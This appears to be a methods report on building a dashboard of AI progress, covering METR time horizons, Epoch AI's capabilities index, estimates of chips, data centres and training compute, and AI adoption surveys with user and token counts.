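An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate. Suppose the longest horizon rises from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, the true horizons are 30 minutes and 4 hours, which is still three doublings.

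Over a long record, even errors that don't cancel have little effect on the growth rate. Lee puts GPT-2's horizon at about 2 seconds and GPT-5's at about 3 hours, a rise of 5,400 times, or 12.4 doublings. If one of these horizons is wrong by a factor of two, the true number of doublings is 11.4 or 13.4, so the doubling time changes by less than 10%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by treating the human times as uncertain instead of exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

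### When the growth rate fails as well

Errors in the human task times distort the doubling time if they are larger for long tasks than for short ones. In the January 2026 version, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. Suppose the longest horizon appears to rise from 15 minutes to 8 hours in 18 months, five doublings, or one every 3.6 months. If the long tasks really take people half as long as METR's experts estimated, the horizon rose only to 4 hours, and the doubling time is 4.5 months. ErnestScribbler describes a possible bias in the other direction. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and progress would be faster than it looks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

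Recent trends are also less secure than long ones. A horizon that goes from 3 hours to 12 has doubled only twice, so an error of a factor of two at one end would make the true number one or three. The choice of starting year matters too, as METR's doubling times for the two versions show:

| Start of the trend | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks | Growth per year, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
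| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using some older estimates | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Changing the tasks also changed the measured gap between models. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the original tasks and 59 times as long on the new ones, although the models themselves were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and regards the new set as better overall.

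METR changed the tasks again in November 2026. The update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. A dashboard that had printed 89 days in January and then 110 in November would seem to show a slowdown, but the change of tasks could easily account for the difference. The entry needs the version and the starting year next to the doubling time:

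The longest tasks that leading AI systems complete half the time take people about a work week. This length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures come from METR's November 2026 version of this measure and apply to software and similar tasks. They can't be compared directly with figures from earlier versions.

### Work that the tasks leave out

A time horizon is valid only for the kind of task METR used to measure it. METR found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and require no knowledge of a particular company's projects. In its view, a 2-hour task is one that a new hire or outside contractor could finish in 2 hours, while an employee who knew the project might need much less time.

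The November update tried to cover some of this missing work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which AI models judged philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers didn't consider any of them useful, but METR graded newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". These grades form an ordinal scale with few steps, so a dashboard can report "improving, from clearly below the bar to borderline", but not a doubling time.

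Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated by extending METR's measurements with the ECI are 33 times as long as the tasks that models complete at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extended trend. This is a serious objection to predicting the automation of real jobs from a time horizon, but a weaker one to the horizon itself, because employees' tasks are messier and depend more on context than METR's, and METR warns that models do worse on messy tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, however, describes AI agents that built a web browser and a compiler, which would take people weeks or months. Most readers would have expected less from the agents' measured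 horizons.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places AI models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. It relies on item-response theory, a statistical method that schools and examination boards use to compare pupils who answered different questions. The method estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *a* for each benchmark. It chooses them so that the following formula comes as close as possible to the actual scores:

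predicted score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability goes beyond that point.

Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test, a new model has taken only a hard one, and a third model, released between them, has taken both. To keep the arithmetic simple, both tests have a slope of 1.

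| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | Not taken | 73% | 4 |

If the easy test has a difficulty of 0, the old model's score of 50% gives it a capability of 0. The middle model's 88% on the same test puts it 2 units above the easy test. Its 27% on the hard test puts it 1 unit below that test, so the hard test must have a difficulty of 3. The new model's 73% on the hard test puts it 1 unit above that difficulty, at 4. We can therefore compare the old and new models, which never took the same test, because the middle model took both tests. With dozens of benchmarks and many models, no set of estimates will fit every score exactly, so a computer finds the values that fit best overall.

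The choice of 0 for the easy test was arbitrary. Adding 130 to every capability and difficulty would not change the predicted scores, and neither would multiplying them all by 10 and dividing every slope by 10. The ECI is therefore at best an interval scale, so a dashboard can report that a model gained 7 points but not that it became 5% more capable. Nguyen and Fithian see this as a tradeoff of combining many benchmarks, since METR uses a single set of tasks and can express ability in hours, which are easier to understand.

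The index also shares some weaknesses of the tests it combines. With a slope of 1, a rise in score from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 units of capability, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.7. One faulty question on a nearly saturated test can therefore have a large effect. Because the method estimates all values together, adding a benchmark can change the values of old models. A dashboard should record the date of each download and redraw the whole line from the latest one, instead of adding new points to an old line.

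### Measuring changes of pace

An index of this kind is better than a single benchmark for showing whether progress has sped up. A model line that gained one unit of capability every year might score 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a test in successive years. Someone who saw only the scores would think progress had slowed after the third year.

Ratios of speeds are valid on an interval scale, even though ratios of levels are not. If a company's models gained 10 points a year and now gain 20, their progress on the index is twice as fast. Changing the zero or the size of the unit would not alter that result.

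The blogger nostalgebraist used the ECI in this way in a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The index for the best available models began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But this acceleration was mainly at OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their scores began to rise twice as fast in late 2025. METR found a similar 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of the index, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). A dashboard that tracks only the best model from any company can't show whether one company or the whole industry is speeding up, so it should also include a line for each large developer.

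The index doesn't show the cause of a change, and neither does an arrow marked "faster". Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was only catching up with the training methods that had sped up OpenAI a year earlier.

Different measures can show very different trends over the same period. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which is their error in predicting text, here measured on the company's own code. This loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 until then. The ECI and a METR index show no matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation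 that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output.

Loss and the index certainly don't measure the same thing. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives values that Anthropic published for both, using its own version of the index:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
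| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the ECI. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, yet it scores 12 points below o3. The difference comes largely from the second stage of training, which Kaplan warned that loss would not measure. A company can also change its loss figures by altering the test's format. A dashboard that includes both measures should give each its own row. If it also has a row for the overall pace of progress at OpenAI in 2026, the entry should be "measures disagree", with a note that loss is falling about seven times as fast as before while the pace on the ECI has not changed.

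## Measures of computing power

Part of the rise in AI's capability comes from computing power. Developers generally train new models with more of it than old ones, and they use additional computing power when a model works through a hard problem. Computing power is a ratio-scale measure that never saturates. But companies publish few of the figures, so outsiders have to estimate most of them.

Computing power passes through several stages before it reaches a user. A company such as Nvidia sells AI chips, and the buyer installs them in a data centre and powers them. A developer then uses some of the chips for weeks or months to train a model, and later uses chips to run it for customers and staff.

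| Stage | Usual unit | What companies disclose | What outsiders infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | H100 equivalents per quarter | Revenue, and now and then a total number of chips | How many of each type |
| Chips installed | H100 equivalents at a site | The size of some large sites | How many chips are running |
| Data-centre power | Megawatts | Permit applications and plans | How much capacity is ready today |
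| Training one model | FLOP | Almost nothing about the newest models | The total, from chips, time and efficiency |
| Running models | Operations, or the number of AI agents supported | Occasional totals for spending or power | Capacity, but rarely actual use |

### Operations, chip equivalents and megawatts

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at a precision common in training.

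Chips differ so much in computing power that counting them is misleading. Epoch AI's figures for the first quarter of 2024 include about 551,000 of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips and 416,000 of Google's small TPU v5e chips. The Google chips were 76% as numerous but had only 15% as much total computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, therefore converts every chip into H100 equivalents. It divides the chip's top speed in low-precision (8-bit) operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's newer TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents. These figures use theoretical top speeds, and real work often runs slower because chips wait for data from memory or from each other.

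A power figure can refer to three things. A chip's thermal design power is roughly the most power it can draw for a sustained period, which is 700 watts for an H100. IT power covers all the computing equipment, including memory and network switches. Total site power adds cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI puts total site power at roughly twice the design power of the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, had 200,000 chips in March 2025 and needed 300 megawatts. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 140 megawatts, and doubling that gives 280 megawatts, which is close to the reported figure.

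### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia rarely says how many chips it has sold, but it reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI works from one to the other as follows:

1. It takes Nvidia's revenue from computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Software and cloud services account for a little of this, so it treats 95% to 99% as hardware.
2. It divides the revenue among types of chip, mostly on the basis of what Nvidia tells investors. For example, Nvidia said that its Blackwell chips made up nearly 70% of this revenue in the quarter to April 2025.
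3. It divides each type's revenue by an average price. Nvidia doesn't publish prices, so Epoch AI collects press reports and analysts' estimates and sets a range. For H100s and H200s sold in 2024 the range is $25,000 to $32,000.
4. It converts the resulting number of chips into H100 equivalents.

The number of chips estimated from revenue depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to H100s and H200s up to October 2025. That would mean 4.2 million chips at an average price of $30,000, or 5 million at $25,000.

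In an unusual disclosure in late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. These figures provide a check on Epoch AI's model, which gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The model was therefore 8% too high for the older chips and 15% too low for the newer ones. The two errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, which is 2% too low, but the model's total computing power is about 7% too low if each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s.

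Epoch AI gives 90% intervals for most of its estimates, and the top of an interval is typically about twice the bottom. The intervals for Nvidia are narrower. For the last quarter of 2023, the database lists 422,172 H100s and H200s, with an interval from 355,867 to 500,558. Epoch AI keeps the extra digits because adding rounded numbers gives less accurate totals, but a dashboard should print "about 420,000 (360,000 to 500,000)". Estimates for other companies are weaker, and Epoch AI describes its intervals for Huawei's chips as "relatively unprincipled" in its notes. A dashboard can therefore report chips sold as a rounded number with a range, as long as it uses each company's own range.

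### Announced, built and operating capacity: Colossus 2

Epoch AI counts chips once they are delivered and ready to install, and it doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. Its running total therefore measures the computing power delivered to date, which is probably somewhat more than the amount in use.

Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to find out what is in place at particular sites. Cooling equipment in the images is a useful clue, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. An image can't show whether the chips inside a finished building are switched on.

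A dashboard should keep three kinds of capacity apart. Announced capacity is what a company has promised or asked permission for. Built capacity has its buildings, cooling and power supply in place. Operating capacity has chips that are running. The history of Colossus 2, a larger site in Memphis owned by SpaceX's AI division, shows how quickly a figure can go out of date:

| Date | H100 equivalents | Basis |
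|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0 | Epoch AI's estimate for that date |
| October 2025 | 280,000 | Epoch AI's estimate for that date |
| April 2026 | 560,000 | Epoch AI's estimate for that date |
| July 2026 | 1.1 million | Projection published in June |
| November 2026 | 1.475 million | Epoch AI's estimate for an operating site |

The last value comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page about the site, and the others from Epoch AI's table of record-setting data centres. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated the site's IT power at 946 megawatts, which made it the largest operating AI data centre. Winer's *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI* (2026) gives 1,246 megawatts in December and reports that Elon Musk expected the site to be about twice that size within about 30 days. The increase from 946 to 1,246 megawatts represents 32% growth only if both figures cover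 the same equipment. A switch from IT power to total site power could produce an increase of that size with no new chips.

Musk's doubling is announced capacity, and so is all of Colossus 3, which SpaceX wants to build in Arizona. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that the company has requested up to 6 gigawatts. The county had not yet voted on the project in late November. A list of the largest data centres that mixed plans with operating sites would put Colossus 3 far ahead of Colossus 2, although it cannot yet run a single model. A fair set of entries would be:

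Colossus 2 is operating with about 950 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate. Colossus 3 has been announced at up to 6 gigawatts but was still awaiting local approval in November 2026.

Megawatts are also an unreliable guide to computing power. In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed Amazon's New Carlisle site at about 1.1 gigawatts and 700,000 H100 equivalents. Colossus 2 now has about twice the computing power on a similar amount of electricity, because its chips do more operations per watt. Improving chip efficiency also explains why, in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every 7 months since mid-2024, while the record for IT power has doubled every 10.

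Adding up the sites' computing power is riskier than tracking the largest site. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*, reports that Epoch AI's sites covered about 27% of the world's AI computing power in July 2026. By September they covered 44%, mainly because Epoch AI had added sites to its list. A chart of the total would therefore show rapid growth that came mostly from better coverage rather than new construction. Duplicate rows can also inflate the total. One version of the table of record-setting sites contained a row called "TEST for cooling quantities", whose dates and values match those of Google's site in Omaha, so a program that summed the rows would have counted Omaha twice.

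### Flow and stock

Chips sold in one quarter are a flow, and all chips sold so far are a stock. The two can grow at different rates. Epoch AI found that new installations in 2025 were 2.7 times those of 2024, while the stock tripled. For example, if the stock at the end of 2024 was 100 units, 74 of them installed that year, then 2025 added 2.7 × 74, or about 200 units, and the stock rose to about 300.

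If companies then added another 200 units in 2026, the flow would be unchanged, but the stock would rise by 67% to 500. Journalists could report either that growth in AI computing had stopped or that AI computing had grown by two-thirds, depending on which measure they used.

Epoch AI publishes two well-known series, one measuring a flow and the other a stock. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, measured in H100 equivalents, has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates the stock in a different unit, the capacity of all chips sold to date to run AI agents. Agents often read long documents and records of earlier steps, so running them depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with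 other chips. Newer systems have improved more at this than at arithmetic.

The 2.5 figure is useful for judging how fast chipmakers are expanding, and the 4.6 figure for judging how many agents could work at once, though the latter would be different for short questions to a chatbot. Because the two figures measure different things, neither is the single growth rate of AI computing power.

Li found that the stock of computing power had grown 2.6 times over the same year. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 suggests that chips became about 1.8 times as good at running agents. This comparison is valid because both figures cover the same chips over the same period. Dividing by 2.5, the growth in the flow, gives a similar answer only because the flow and the stock happened to be growing at almost the same rate. In the example above, companies added the same 200 units two years running, so the stock grew by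 a factor of 1.67 and the flow by a factor of 1. Dividing the first by the second would suggest that chips had improved by two-thirds even if every one was identical.

Similar numbers for other quantities add to the confusion:

| Quantity | Kind | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | Flow | 2.5 times a year since 2024 |
| Computing power of all chips sold to date | Stock | 2.6 times in a year |
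| Capacity of all those chips to run agents | Stock | 4.6 times in a year |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | Record | Doubles every 7 months (3.3 times a year) |
| IT power of the largest data centre | Record | Doubles every 10 months (2.3 times a year) |
| Operations used to train leading language models | Level at the frontier | 5 times a year since 2020 |

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* describes growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. "Capacity" suggests a stock, but the trend came from quarterly sales, which are a flow. A dashboard that replaced this 3.3 with the later estimate of 2.5 would seem to show a slowdown during 2026. Much of the difference comes from the starting date, because the older trend includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold. Bogaart and colleagues mention some signs of a further slowdown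 since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between generations of chips. By the end of July, Nvidia had not recorded any revenue from Rubin, its next generation. The entry for the flow should therefore be "rising about 2.5 times a year", with no claim about whether that rate is changing.

### Training compute

The number of operations used to train a model was once one of the best-known measures of AI progress. For the newest models, it is now the least reliable measure of computing power because developers rarely disclose it.

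An outsider can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the length of the run. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% of top speed. The total is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If an outsider knows the number of chips but knows only that the training run lasted 60 to 120 days at 30% to 50% of top speed, the total could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 5.2 × 10²⁶ operations. For many recent models, outsiders don't know the number of chips either.

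In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, could not rule out that some company had already done a larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. A later estimate left this largely unresolved. The largest known run on Epoch AI's list in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, a model from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the usual fivefold yearly growth had continued, the largest run a year later would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

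Developers have the hardware for a training run larger than Grok 4's. Running all of Colossus 2's November 2026 chips for 90 days at 40% of top speed would provide about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nine times the figure for Grok 4. But four companies share the site, and they also need chips for experiments and customers. No larger run is known, which might mean that developers kept one quiet or used their computing power for other things.

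As with time horizons, an error in the latest value has little effect on the long-run growth rate, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4 to 6. The same stability makes the rate a poor way to detect a recent change. If training compute had grown fivefold a year for five years and then stopped, the average over six years would still be 3.8 times a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows the growth rate "since 2020". A more cautious row would also give the date of the last model with a usable estimate, and would have a lower bound for the level:

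The largest known training run, for Grok 4 (2025), used at least about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers have not disclosed figures for many newer models, so larger runs may exist.

### Running models

Companies disclose a little more about their total computing power than about any one training run. OpenAI has published the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts into about 1.7 million chip equivalents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Both figures combine the computing used to train models with the computing used to run them.

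Estimates of the world's capacity to run AI models depend on which model is assumed to be running. Epoch AI assumed that 3.4 million of Nvidia's newest chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, were all running one Chinese model, Kimi K2.6. It considered three kinds of request, from short questions to agents' long requests. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) instead started from forecasts of memory-chip shipments. They concluded that the hardware produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. They add that delays in building data centres could hold back use of this hardware.

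Such a result supports an order of magnitude at most, and the entry has to name the model. The result also describes only capacity. Chips may sit idle or do other work, so the computing power that companies actually use to run models is "Not measurable at present" from outside.

### What disclosure would change

Chan and colleagues propose a metric for how computing power is divided among uses, which would fill much of this gap. If a company with 1.7 million chip equivalents disclosed that it had used 50% of its computing power to serve customers last quarter and 15% for training, a dashboard could report about 850,000 chip equivalents for serving customers.

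The disclosure would also show how large a secret training run could have been, giving the training entry an upper bound as well as a lower one. If the company used its whole 15% share to train one model throughout the quarter, with the chips running at 40% of top speed, the run would come to about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company could not have completed a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that quarter unless its chips had worked far more efficiently than usual.

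Percentages are much less useful without a total. Anthropic said that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week, but readers can't convert that share into chips or operations because the total is missing. Companies would also need common definitions. When a model writes practice problems for training its successor, one company might count the work as running a model and another might count it as training one. Until companies agree on definitions, a dashboard can track each company's shares over time but shouldn't compare them across companies.

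Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to a government for the most sensitive data. These would improve that government's own dashboard but not the public one. Published figures would vary in reliability. An auditor can check a company's total against its electricity bills and chip purchases. How the company divides that total between uses is harder to verify, because the same chip can serve customers during the day and run experiments at night, and only the company's own records show when it did each.

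## Measures of use and of effects on work

Dashboards track how many people use AI and how much they rely on it through surveys, payment records and companies' own counts. Figures on how companies divide their computing power wouldn't show this, even if companies disclosed them. Dashboards usually call these measures of use "adoption", but the word can mean very different things. Imagine an economy of 99 firms with 10 workers each and one firm with 1,000. Only the large firm uses AI, and only 50 of its staff do so. The adoption rate is 1% of firms, 50% of workers if it counts everyone whose employer uses AI, or 2.5% of workers if it counts only those who use AI themselves.

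Measures of use also depend on the period they cover. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* calls a business an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service, and a user if it paid during a particular period. In a fixed group of businesses, the share of adopters can't fall even if half of them cancel their subscriptions, so a dashboard shouldn't report it as a direction.

| Measure | Best form | Example of wording |
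|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI at all in a recent period | Number | "25% of US businesses with employees said they had used AI in the past two weeks" |
| Workers who use AI daily | Number | "15% of US employees said they use AI every day in their job" |
| Accounts active in a week or a month | Company figure, with its period | "The company said that more than 650 million people used its app each month" |
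| Tokens (pieces of text) that models process | Direction, with one row per company | "Rising, by the company's own count" |
| Tasks completed | "Not measurable at present" | Those words |

The survey entries need the word "said", because people may not notice AI that is built into other software. A count of completed tasks would be closest to what most readers want to know, but it has no clear unit, since an email and a rebuilt computer program could each count as one task. A company can count tasks by its own rule, as Anthropic did for its research, but counts from different companies can't be added together.

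### Recent results for the United States

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the business survey with the broadest coverage, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists its results in a table. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* gives the results of a Gallup survey of workers. Ramp, which sells company payment cards and bill-payment software, tracks its customers' payments to AI companies. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026), reports the latest figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) includes a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta.

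| Source | What counts as use | Population | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | The business used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks | Businesses with employees, each counted once | October 19 to November 1, 2026 | 25.0% |
| Gallup | The worker uses AI in their role at least a few times a year | Employed adults | Second quarter of 2026 | 52% |
| Gallup | The worker uses AI in their role daily | Employed adults | Second quarter of 2026 | 15% |
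| Ramp | The business paid for an AI product that month | Ramp's business customers | October 2026 | 56.8% |
| Atlanta Fed | An executive says the firm uses AI | Firms, in proportion to their number of employees | November 2025 | 78% |

Gallup's two results come from the same workers and differ only in how often a worker must use AI to be counted. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp) gives the low threshold behind the higher result, but a headline that half of workers use AI would usually leave it out.

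The measured rate of AI use also depends heavily on how firms are weighted. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census supplement covering November 2025 to January 2026 found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Firms with at least 250 employees are the most likely to use AI, and they employ 56.2% of workers although they make up only 0.9% of American firms.

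Allen thinks that differences in samples and units are probably the biggest reason the surveys disagree. Yet weighting reduces the 60-point gap between the Census Bureau's 18% and the executives' 78% at the end of 2025 by only 14 points, so the other 46 must have other causes. Executives may know more about their firm's use of AI than the person who fills in the Census form, or they may feel pressure to say the firm uses it. Census respondents may also think the question refers only to substantial use. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes.

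*Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a post by the St. Louis Fed (a regional bank of the US central bank), points out that Ramp's index misses free tools and AI features inside other software. These omissions should make Ramp's figure too low, but it is more than twice the Census figure, most likely because Ramp's customers are not typical businesses. The post opens by claiming that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI, when it should say "more than half of the businesses in Ramp's data". Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) compares its own 50.4% for March with the government's 18.9% and says surveys are often unreliable, but most of that gap could exist even if both figures were accurate.

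Ramp's index may also have a series break. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announced changes to the index's method and a new focus on spending per employee, because the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". In the index, that share was still 56.8% in October 2026 and rising by 1 point a month, a pace at which it would take more than three and a half years to reach 100%. The new focus is still a good idea, because an adoption rate counts firms equally however much they spend. The median firm in Ramp's data spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the top 1% spend a median of $10,200.

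Other surveys give still higher results. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI. More than a third of respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Benaich warns against averaging such results and recommends printing the population, period and definition next to every percentage.

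### How the Census question changed

Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows the rate rising from about 10% to 17%. A government shutdown had also interrupted the survey for six weeks, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. But the old series was growing by only about 4 points a year, so six weeks of growth would account for about half a point of the rise.

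The narrow question had misled people for two years, and the St. Louis Fed notes that several early papers took its low results as evidence that firms were slow to adopt AI. The new question may still miss much of firms' AI use. In a European survey that asks firms about eight specific AI technologies, on average five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. If American firms followed the European pattern, about 34% of them would have been using AI in early 2025, twice the share measured with the new question that November. One possible reason for the gap is that a list of specific technologies helps people remember what their firm uses.

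The question changed again on October 19, 2026, after an executive order renamed AI. The new version, quoted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026), asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that the old name was artificial intelligence. The same revision also introduced new examples, such as SI agents for customer service.

The share of businesses saying yes was 24.6% in the last survey before this change, and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. If each survey gets about 20,000 replies, as in late 2025, the standard error of the difference between two surveys is at least 0.4 points. The drop from 24.6% to 24.2% therefore counts as "no clear difference". Each survey goes to 200,000 businesses, and the standard error does not account for bias from those that don't reply.

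The share of businesses that answer "do not know" is a clearer sign of trouble. It rose from 10% or 11% in late 2025 to 13.9% after the change, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase. If about 25% say yes and 14% don't know, the true share using AI among those who replied could be from 25% to 39%.

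A chart of this series should have three separate lines, one for each version of the question. It should also mark the end of July 2026, when the bureau's yearly change of sample was due. The share rose by about 0.25 points per survey before then and by about 0.56 points per survey from then until early October. Adoption may really have sped up, but the dashboard should say that the sample changed at the same time. An entry could read:

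Among US businesses with employees, 25% said they had used AI in the past two weeks (October 19 to November 1, 2026). The share rose from 17% in November 2025 to 25% in early October 2026. The Census Bureau then changed the question, so later results are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

### Stanford's Adoption Monitor

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Adoption Monitor, *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, is a good model for reporting several surveys at once. It shows their results side by side instead of averaging them. Each chart has a plain sentence above it giving the main result, and where surveys of use at work disagree, the sentence lists which ones show a rise and which one shows a fall. The page also includes a dated summary, citations for every survey and a warning that people may not report AI built into tools such as spell checkers.

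The monitor reports how many people use AI separately from how often they use it. In one series, 62% of Americans said in May 2026 that they used generative AI at work or in their personal lives. Nearly 90% of those users used it every week, but only about a quarter used it every day. Readers could easily mistake these shares of users for shares of the population, so a dashboard that copies this display should also state that about 16% of people use it daily (a quarter of 62%).

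### User counts and token counts

Companies choose the period over which they count users. In October 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and Alphabet said that its Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users. If 100 million people use an app every week and another 100 million use it one week in four, the app has 200 million monthly users but only 125 million weekly users. Weekly users are also monthly users, so ChatGPT had at least 800 million monthly users. A dashboard could have reported that ChatGPT was ahead, but not by how much. Alphabet's 2026 figure of 1 billion Gemini users can't be used to update the comparison because Alphabet didn't say what period it covered.

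Bundled features cause larger differences. In July 2025 Alphabet reported 450 million monthly users for the Gemini app and more than 2 billion for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above some Google search results. People choose to open the app, but they can become users of AI Overviews just by searching. A company can therefore gain a billion AI users by adding AI to a popular product, even if those people didn't choose to use it.

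Token counts are even harder to compare. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, but each developer divides text by its own rules. Companies also count different products. In October 2025 OpenAI reported 6 billion tokens a minute, or about 260 trillion in a 30-day month, through its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. Alphabet reported 1.3 quadrillion a month, five times as many, but its total included its own products, such as Search, while OpenAI's left out ChatGPT. For API customers alone, Alphabet reported 7 billion tokens a minute, only 17% more than OpenAI.

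A rise in one company's token count doesn't mean that people are getting more done. An AI agent that rereads a 50,000-token document at each of 20 steps uses a million tokens on one task. Lower prices also encourage heavier use. Kharazian reports that the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in October 2026, so a customer whose spending stayed the same could buy 27% more tokens.

### Layoffs and construction jobs

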